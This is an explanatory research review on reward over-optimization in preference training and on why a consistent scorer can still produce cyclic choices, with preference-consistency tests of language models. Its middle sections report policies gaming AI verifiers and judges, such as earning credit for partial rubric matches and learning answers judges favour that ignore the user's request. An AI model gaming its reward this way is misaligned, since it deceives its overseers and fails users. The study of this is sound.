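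Over-optimization remains a problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it in RLHF, DPO and methods that select among finished answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reproduced it with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. When their AI judges scored answers without reasoning first, policies received rising scores from the judge used in training but eventually falling scores from a stronger judge.

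Developers therefore commonly limit how far the policy may move from the reference model, which leaves some of its disagreements with the scorer in place. Aouad and colleagues call such a limit the consensus recipe and ask how large it should be. In a simplified model of preference training, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With σ = 1 and pM = 1,000, the data limit the gain to 3.9 points. Moving further than 7.6 nats can't raise that ceiling, though it gives the policy more room to exploit errors. Doubling the useful distance would take about two million relevant comparisons instead of 1,000.

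In the experiments, the best achievable gain grew with the amount of data roughly as this formula predicts. The experiments tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates the optimal RLHF policy, but involved no policy training or human raters.

The usual way of enforcing the limit, a penalty during training, has less support. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. At the same distance, the penalty raised only the small reward model's score. It stopped the policy sooner, much as ending the run early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Liu, Yu and colleagues also found no benefit from a penalty and trained without one.

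A penalty holds the policy back both where the scorer is right and where it is wrong. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without repairing the scores. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the reward also accepted some wrong answers, but training without a strong penalty made those answers rarer, and accuracy reached 97.8%. Raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 kept the policy close to the base model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers and cut accuracy to 82.1%. In that situation, the penalty helps only if the base model's mix is better than the one training would otherwise produce.

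### Errors that help the policy learn

A scorer can give an answer the wrong score and still train a better policy than the correct scores would. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified policy and classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial.

Suppose one answer is excellent, with a true reward of 1, one is mediocre, with a reward of 0.8, and all others have a reward of −1. The policy produces the excellent answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, so its average reward is −0.62. Both answers are well above average, so training pushes both up. The strength of each push is the answer's advantage (its reward minus the average) multiplied by its probability, which is 0.016 for the excellent answer and 0.284 for the mediocre one. The policy can therefore end up producing the mediocre answer almost every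 time, and learning then nearly stops.

If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the average falls to −0.98. The mediocre answer is then slightly below average, so training pushes it down and raises only the excellent answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and no similarity between the answers. When answers resemble each other, raising the mediocre one can also raise the excellent one, so correct scores may do no harm.

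Benign errors in the reward model make little difference to training. If a bad answer deserves −1 but receives −0.7, it still scores below a policy average of −0.62 and usually gains no probability. Errors on answers the policy almost never writes also have little effect. A harmful error gives a bad answer the highest score, or at least a score high enough for the policy to get stuck on it.

Something similar happened when a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained to follow two formatting instructions at once. Giving half credit to answers that followed only one instruction sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one, while giving those answers no credit could lead it to learn both. This happened when one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, and even then half credit sometimes worked better.

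If errors differ this much in their effects, an error count is a poor basis for choosing a reward model. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model to measure the true improvement. They compared this improvement with each reward model's ranking accuracy, and with a corrected accuracy that ignored errors unlikely to do harm. The corrected accuracy usually predicted the improvement better, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. So even when a person judges that the scorer misranked a pair, that judgment isn't enough to determine whether the mistake hurt the policy.

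### When the policy adopts the scorer's mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often policies learn their scorers' errors instead of escaping them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a list of criteria, and an AI verifier decided which ones an answer met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers had three stronger models from different companies check the criteria that the verifier had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

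When GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. GPT-4o-mini often accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or only touched on the right topic. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited this verifier in the same way. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200, and a quarter of the gain was gone by step 450.

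The problem was visible in the policy's own probabilities but not in the weak verifier's scores. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the criteria. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write by default what it would write with the criteria. Within each run, changes in the gap closely followed the stronger models' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, while the verifier's scores kept rising until the end or close to it.

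A stronger verifier couldn't fix criteria that left out something important. Even when the model was trained with the stronger verifier, AI judges that used the criteria preferred it to the original model, while judges without the criteria preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Liu, Yu and colleagues found that a policy can fool the independent judge as well. When their AI judges reasoned before scoring, the trained policies did very well with both the training judge and the stronger judge. But the researchers found on inspection that the policies had learned a kind of answer that AI judges rate highly even though it doesn't do what the user asked. An 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of comparisons on a public creative-writing test, which used a different AI judge. If several judges share a weakness, their agreement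 with the policy doesn't show that the policy is right.

Policies don't adopt all of their scorers' mistakes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that AI judges sometimes accept as correct solutions to mathematics problems. For each kind, they multiplied how often the starting policy wrote it by how often the judge accepted it. If the policy writes one kind 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of those answers, a training step with 256 answers rewards that kind 0.7 times on average. If the policy writes another kind 3% of the time and the judge accepts 40%, the same step rewards it 3.1 times on average. The policy should exploit the second kind sooner, even though the judge is worse at rejecting the first.

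Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The kind of exploitation with the highest product came first in all 12, while the kind the judge accepted most often came first in only six. All 12 runs used hard problems, on which a worthless answer is often the only one in its group to receive a reward and so gets a large advantage.

Lyu and colleagues had to add these answers to the policy's earlier training to get any exploitation. Without that step, only 19 of 174,760 answers were of any of the 14 kinds. Because the policy almost never wrote answers that would have revealed the judge's mistakes, it exploited nothing in 300 training steps, even against the most vulnerable of the four main judges.

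## Why a transitive scorer does not yield a transitive chooser

A policy that disagrees with its scorer over single pairs can end up with choices that form a loop, even though the scorer's numbers can never form one. For example, a travel assistant might recommend the train over the bus, the bus over the plane, and the plane over the train. Economists call choices *transitive* if they never loop like this. A traveller who followed the assistant's advice and paid a small fee for each change of ticket could end up with the original ticket and less money, which philosophers call a money pump.

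A scorer gives every option a real number, so its rankings can't form such loops. If the train scores higher than the bus and the bus higher than the plane, the train scores higher than the plane. One appealing argument is that an agent trained on a single score would therefore have coherent preferences by construction.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) makes the familiar point that the Bradley–Terry model "implies transitivity" and so can't represent cyclic preferences. The further claim that an agent trained on a transitive scorer will also choose transitively is harder to find in print, and researchers who work on related questions tend to reject that kind of inference. Halpern, Micha and colleagues write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that a reward model with desirable properties "need not induce a policy that does the same". Mazeika, Yin and colleagues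 warn in *Utility Engineering* (2025) against conflating a reward model with a language model's own values.

The best-known argument for coherent AI concerns the pressures on capable agents and doesn't depend on how anyone scored them in training. Its first premise, which theorems supposedly establish, is that an agent is liable to pursue a strategy worse than another available one unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced agents won't pursue such strategies. The conclusion is that these agents will be coherent. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out this argument in a forum post, *There are no coherence theorems*, and denies that any theorem establishes the first premise.

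### Where the argument holds

An agent that compares all options by one fixed score and takes the highest can't choose in a cycle unless options tie. Without ties, if it takes the train over the bus and the bus over the plane, the train must score higher than the plane, so it also takes the train over the plane. But if an answer checker gives three correct proofs the same reward, an agent that breaks ties by taking whichever proof comes first can choose proof A over B, B over C, and C over A.

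A policy's probabilities on one fixed prompt also put the options in a transitive order, because they are numbers. If the assistant answers "Train, bus or plane?" with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the order is train, bus, plane. This order may differ from the scorer's, because the optimal policy's log-odds between two options are the reference model's log-odds plus the score gap divided by β.

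### Three questions are three prompts

The assistant makes the three choices in a cycle in response to three different prompts: "Train or bus?", "Bus or plane?" and "Train or plane?". The training objective has no term that compares the policy's answers to different prompts. The network uses the same weights for all three, which often makes related answers consistent but doesn't guarantee it. The same applies to a game-playing agent that faces the three choices in three different states.

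A reward model scores a prompt and a response together, so "train" can receive one score as an answer to "Train or bus?" and another as an answer to "Train or plane?". Suppose it gives the train 2 and the bus 1 on "Train or bus?", the bus 7 and the plane 6 on "Bus or plane?", and the plane 0.5 and the train −0.5 on "Train or plane?". Even an agent that always gave the highest-scoring answer would choose the train over the bus, the bus over the plane, and the plane over the train. Training on preference pairs doesn't prevent this, because each pair compares two responses to the same prompt.

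Cyclic human judgments could produce reward model scores that form a cycle across prompts. For example, 73% of raters might favour the train over the bus, 73% the bus over the plane, and 73% the plane over the train. If all three answers are compared on a single prompt, the reward model can't reproduce these majorities. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it ranks responses by the average share of comparisons they win, as the Borda voting rule does. Each answer wins 73% of comparisons with one of the others and 27% with the other, so all three get the same score. But if the raters judge three separate two-option prompts, the reward model can match every majority exactly, and its scores then form a cycle across the prompts.

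### A cycle from consistent scores

The policy's choices can form a cycle even when the scorer is perfectly consistent. Suppose the train scores 2, the bus 1 and the plane 0 on every prompt, and β is 1. The reference model is evenly split between train and bus and between bus and plane, but it favours the plane over the train by 3 nats, or about 20 to 1, perhaps because its training data included many articles that compare the two and recommend flying. The table gives the log-odds for the first option in each prompt.

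| Prompt | Reference log-odds | Score gap divided by β | Optimal log-odds | Optimal policy's usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train or bus? | 0 | +1 | +1 | Train, 73% |
| Bus or plane? | 0 | +1 | +1 | Bus, 73% |
| Train or plane? | −3 | +2 | −1 | Plane, 73% |

This policy maximizes its training objective exactly, and its majority choices form a loop.

The cycle comes from the reference model. Its log-odds around the loop (train over bus, bus over plane, plane over train) add up to 0 + 0 + 3 = 3, and the optimal policy's add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The totals match because the score gaps around the loop are +1, +1 and −2, which cancel, as they must for any consistent scorer. Training can therefore change how the total is divided among the three choices, but not the total. Here, training spread the reference model's imbalance from one prompt evenly over all three.

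The optimal policy can cycle even when the scorer and the reference model's majority choices are both transitive. Suppose the reference model favours the bus over the train by 0.5 nats, the plane over the bus by 0.5, and the plane over the train by 3. Its majority choices rank the plane first, then the bus, then the train. With the same scores and β, the optimal policy picks the train over the bus 62% of the time, the bus over the plane 62% of the time, and the plane over the train 73% of the time, so its majority choices form a cycle.

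### Conditions that rule out a cycle

Because a policy's choices are random, researchers use probabilistic versions of transitivity. Let P(a,b) be the probability that the policy chooses a over b, and suppose that P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least ½.

- **Weak stochastic transitivity** requires P(a,c) to be at least ½ as well, so the majority choices can't cycle.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity** requires P(a,c) to be at least as large as the larger of P(a,b) and P(b,c).

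The strong condition follows if the options lie on a single scale. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that the distance between the two outer options must then be at least as large as the distance from either one to the middle option.

Lowering β restores both conditions in the travel example:

| β | Train over bus | Bus over plane | Train over plane | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 27% | Cycle |
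| 0.5 | 88% | 88% | 73% | Weakly transitive only |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 99.3% | Strongly transitive |

The cycle disappears once β is below two thirds, and strong transitivity returns at one third. A larger imbalance in the reference model would require a smaller β.

A stricter condition works at any β. Under a rule proposed by the psychologist Duncan Luce, every option a has a fixed positive weight v(a), and the probability of choosing it from a set of options S is

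P(a from S) = v(a) / Σ v(b), summed over every b in S.

When there are two options and each weight is e raised to the option's score, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the broader family it belongs to, in which the probability of choosing one option over the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Every model in this family is strongly transitive.

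If the reference model obeys Luce's rule across all the prompts, and the scorer gives each option the same score in all of them, the optimal policy obeys the rule too, with weights

v*(a) = v_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

A cycle is impossible if the reference model follows Luce's rule. For two-option prompts, the rule requires the log-odds around every loop of three options to add up to zero, and there is no particular reason to expect a reference model trained to predict human text to satisfy that exactly. Strong transitivity in the reference model isn't enough to prevent a cycle, since the model with the order plane, bus, train satisfies it and still leads to one.

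Even a policy that obeys Luce's rule may not follow its scorer. Suppose the reference model favours the bus over the train by 2 nats, the plane over the bus by 2, and the plane over the train by 4. At β = 1, the optimal policy's log-odds still favour the same options by 1, 1 and 2 nats. The policy is transitive but ranks the three options in the opposite order to its scorer. A test for cycles therefore can't establish whether a policy follows its scorer.

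Cycles can also arise by chance. If a policy obeys Luce's rule with log-odds of 1, 1 and 2, and a researcher asks each of the three questions once, the sampled answers form a cycle 13% of the time. To detect a real cycle, the researcher has to repeat the questions or read the probabilities directly.

### Tests of language models' choices

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 chat models on 500 described outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." The models saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers averaged over both orders of the two options and, in most experiments, asked each prompt ten times. They drew random triples of outcomes and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle. The probability of a cycle fell sharply as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest, compared with 25% for coin flips.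 When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they chose the option with the highest estimated utility only a little over 60% of the time.

Averaging over both orders affects what the low cycle rate means. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was labelled A. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the resulting 50–50 average as indifference. They have good reasons to, since GPT-4o consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000, and averaging made a utility function fit many models' choices better.

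But a user sees the options in only one order. A model that always picks the first option will answer "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" with A, B and C, so its choices form a cycle. Choosing by order could also lose a model money. If GPT-4o treats $2,990 as it treats $3,000, it would give up $3,000 for the car when the car came first, then give up the car for $2,990 when the money came first. The losses would end once the sum was low enough for it to keep the car in either order.

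Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, measured how much averaging can hide. They gave GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 pairs of short stories, each describing a moral violation, and asked which was worse. Each set of stories covered seven kinds of violation, such as disloyalty and unfairness. The six sets varied in severity, and each was shown in two orders, making 60 tests across the five models. They read the probabilities of the two answers from the models' first output token, so sampling noise can't explain the results.

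In 36 of the 60 tests, the majority choices fitted a single ranking, but the model followed that ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair in only eight. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the violations of it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of probabilities, four of the five models became transitive, with nearly identical rankings. For three of those four, the averaged ranking did not match any of the model's individual sets.

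The percentages exaggerate the conflict between these findings and Mazeika and colleagues'. Seven options make 35 triples, and a cycle in any one of them fails the test. If cycles occurred independently, a rate of about 1.5% per triple would make 40% of sets fail. A chooser that flipped a coin for every pair would pass only 0.2% of the time, so a 60% pass rate indicates a lot of structure. Llama 4 is an exception, because even its averaged choices formed cycles in 11 of the 35 triples, and coin flips would produce about nine on average.

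Wasson and colleagues also averaged over stories of different severity, which might deserve different rankings. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over different presentations of the same two outcomes, which is easier to justify. They found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar when they changed the language, wording or option labels. Wasson and colleagues tested the models without letting them reason first, and reasoning might have changed the answers.

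### One noisy ranking or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) challenges the idea that cycles are noise around a single ranking. The researchers had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four categories: jokes, people in a runaway-car dilemma, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They varied the wording, order and labels. In nearly all cases, violations of strong transitivity were larger than a single ranking with random noise could produce, and violations remained significant with the wording and order fixed.

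In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. These majority choices form a cycle, so no single ranking can fit them, even allowing for noise.

Most of the statistical evidence, however, concerns violations of strong transitivity, which are a weaker challenge to Mazeika and colleagues. Their utility model gives each outcome its own amount of noise, so it can violate strong transitivity without producing a cycle. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. The first beats the second 92% of the time but beats the third only 65% of the time. The violation comes from uncertainty about the third outcome, and the average utilities still give a clear ranking.

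Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model draws on several internally consistent rankings, and that combining them by vote produces cycles, as it can in an election. Assuming several rankings often predicted held-out choices better than assuming one. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices in the car dilemma required the equivalent of about five rankings. But one ranking was enough for Gemma 3 12B on jokes, populations and half-lives, where its choices also violated strong transitivity, so a mixture of rankings doesn't explain those violations.

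Any consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a loop, so under a mixture of such rankings, the probabilities of the three choices can't add up to more than 200%. The optimal policy in the travel example makes each of these choices 73% of the time, a total of 219%. No such mixture could produce those probabilities, but a consistent scorer and a reference model that varies with the prompt did.

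Wasson and colleagues tested this limit too. Only 13 of their 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, while 36 had majority choices that fitted a single ranking. The travel policy at β = 0.5 also has transitive majority choices, but its probabilities of 88%, 88% and 73% are too far apart for a mixture. Dependence on the prompt could thus explain some of the results that a mixture can't, but neither study traced its models' choices to their reference models.

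### Whether newer models are more consistent

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, start work on the task they chose, so that the choice had a consequence. On Quora-style questions, more capable models tended to have fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. This was partly because some weaker models favoured whichever option came first or second. Without the models with strong position biases, the correlation was −0.60 on the questions and −0.25 on a separate set of professional tasks. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 is indistinguishable from zero.

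Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility estimation with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. A fitted ranking predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The models also passed checks for transitivity, which are informative because high accuracy does not rule out cycles. If choices departed from a ranking 5.6% of the time, independently for each pair, about 5% of triples would be cyclic. But using the preferred outcomes as incentives did not reliably affect how well the models performed tasks.

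Consistency also depends on the kind of question. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred how four model configurations weighed missed diagnoses against false alarms. The decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent, and the models described their own trade-offs poorly. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked for numerical judgments based on a person's stated preferences and found that no single stable utility function fitted the judgments. Neither experiment measured cycles, but both give reason not to assume that a ranking inferred from one kind of question will predict answers to another.

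### Before and after training

None of the results so far isolates the effect of a scorer, because they all come from models that had finished training. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to test the same model before and after preference training.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) appears to be the closest published test. It compared five base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with their five chat or instruct versions. The models chose between gambles, such as a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 and an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75. The experiment used five sets of gambles, six ways of writing the question and ten random seeds, and produced 60,000 choices.

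Song and colleagues tested whether each model's choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and whether they fit a mixture of rankings. They found substantial evidence of a violation in 11 of 600 tests, all in chat or instruct models and seven in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Ten of the 11 were failures of the mixture test. Weak transitivity failed only once in the 150 tests of tuned models, so the results are little evidence that tuning introduced cycles.

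The base models may have passed because they had hardly any preferences. Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of each pair, so a model that always picks the gamble listed first is recorded as choosing each gamble 50% of the time, and it passes both tests. Some base models also rambled instead of choosing until the researchers limited answers to a single token. The gamble results fit this explanation, since the mixture model consistently matched the base models' choices best and 50–50 choices lie well inside its limits.

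The comparison also can't separate the effects of preference training from those of the supervised training before it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two stages, using survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree. Liu and colleagues first used supervised training to give 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, then trained them further with DPO. When the DPO data contained equal shares of both groups' opinions, the copies stayed close to the leanings they had before DPO. This is consistent with the reference model's preferences surviving in the trained policy, as the travel cycle requires, but Liu and colleagues didn't test for cycles.

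Their design could be adapted to do so. A researcher would measure the log-odds around a loop in the model before preference training, the scorer's gaps around the same loop, and the log-odds in the trained policy. At the optimum,

policy's loop total = reference model's loop total + scorer's loop total / β.

If the scorer's total is zero, any nonzero loop total in an optimal policy comes from the reference model. If the scorer's total is not zero, the scorer is inconsistent across the prompts. If the two sides of the equation differ, training has not reached its optimum.

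### Whether search or further training would remove the cycles

A defender of the original argument could accept all this and reply that stronger optimization will bring the chooser into line with the scorer. Reranking does this in the travel example. The trained policy answers "Train or plane?" with "train" only 27% of the time. If a scorer picks the best of three samples, the answer is "train" 61% of the time. Picking from 16 samples raises this to 99% and removes the cycle.

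Reranking works because the scorer is consistent and the policy produces the better option fairly often. If the scores formed a cycle across prompts, reranking would make the policy follow that cycle more reliably. Search guided by a value head can also go wrong when the head's predictions are wrong, and a robot's actor can get stuck at a local maximum of its critic's scores that isn't the highest. The improvement lasts only while the scorer helps choose the output, and most chatbots don't use a scorer this way.

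Some systems rerank with a language model that compares answers in pairs, and such a judge isn't guaranteed to be transitive. It can produce a cycle by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a rate of 10.8% for Llama 3 8B Instruct on chat data. Rates from different tests are hard to compare because they depend on which triples are counted. Coin flips produce a cycle in 25% of all triples, but in 50% of those in which the judge has already chosen A over B and B over C. When a judge's choices form a cycle, the winner of a knockout contest among the three answers depends on which two it compares first.

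Developers could instead train an agent on the losses that its cycles cause. If a simulated trader took the travel assistant through the cycle and charged a fee at each step, reinforcement learning could penalize the loss. But the loss would have to occur within a single training episode. When three users ask the three questions in separate conversations, each answer gets its own reward and no episode contains a loss. With 500 outcomes there are also more than 20 million possible triples, so the agent would have to generalize from a small sample of them.

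An agent could also avoid the losses without becoming transitive. It might remember its earlier trades and refuse the one that would complete a loop, yet still choose cyclically when it has no memory of them. This is a problem for the coherence argument that Thornley criticizes, because an agent can avoid exploitation in one setting without having a single ranking that applies in all settings.

The pressure towards coherence may also be so weak that it is often irrelevant, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* suggests. The essay also points out that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function, for instance one that values the agent's actual history above every other. In the travel example, the assistant's choices would be coherent if "the train when the alternative was a bus" and "the train when the alternative was a plane" counted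 as different outcomes, but coherence would then no longer rule out any behaviour.

Mathematical results that do rule out some behavior need stricter assumptions. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* connects an agent's policy to a value function over final states and allows no reward along the way. According to the post, uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof". A deployed assistant usually has that uncertainty, since it doesn't know what the user has asked elsewhere or will do with the answer.

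It is also not obvious that developers should want one ranking for every situation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an agent need not maximize expected utility to be rational or to succeed in practice. It proposes tools that are coherent only within a particular role and for a limited time, and so would have no incentive to keep operating after that time. A developer of such a travel assistant would need to remove loops in its choices among tickets, but would not need to put its choices in unrelated tasks on a common scale.
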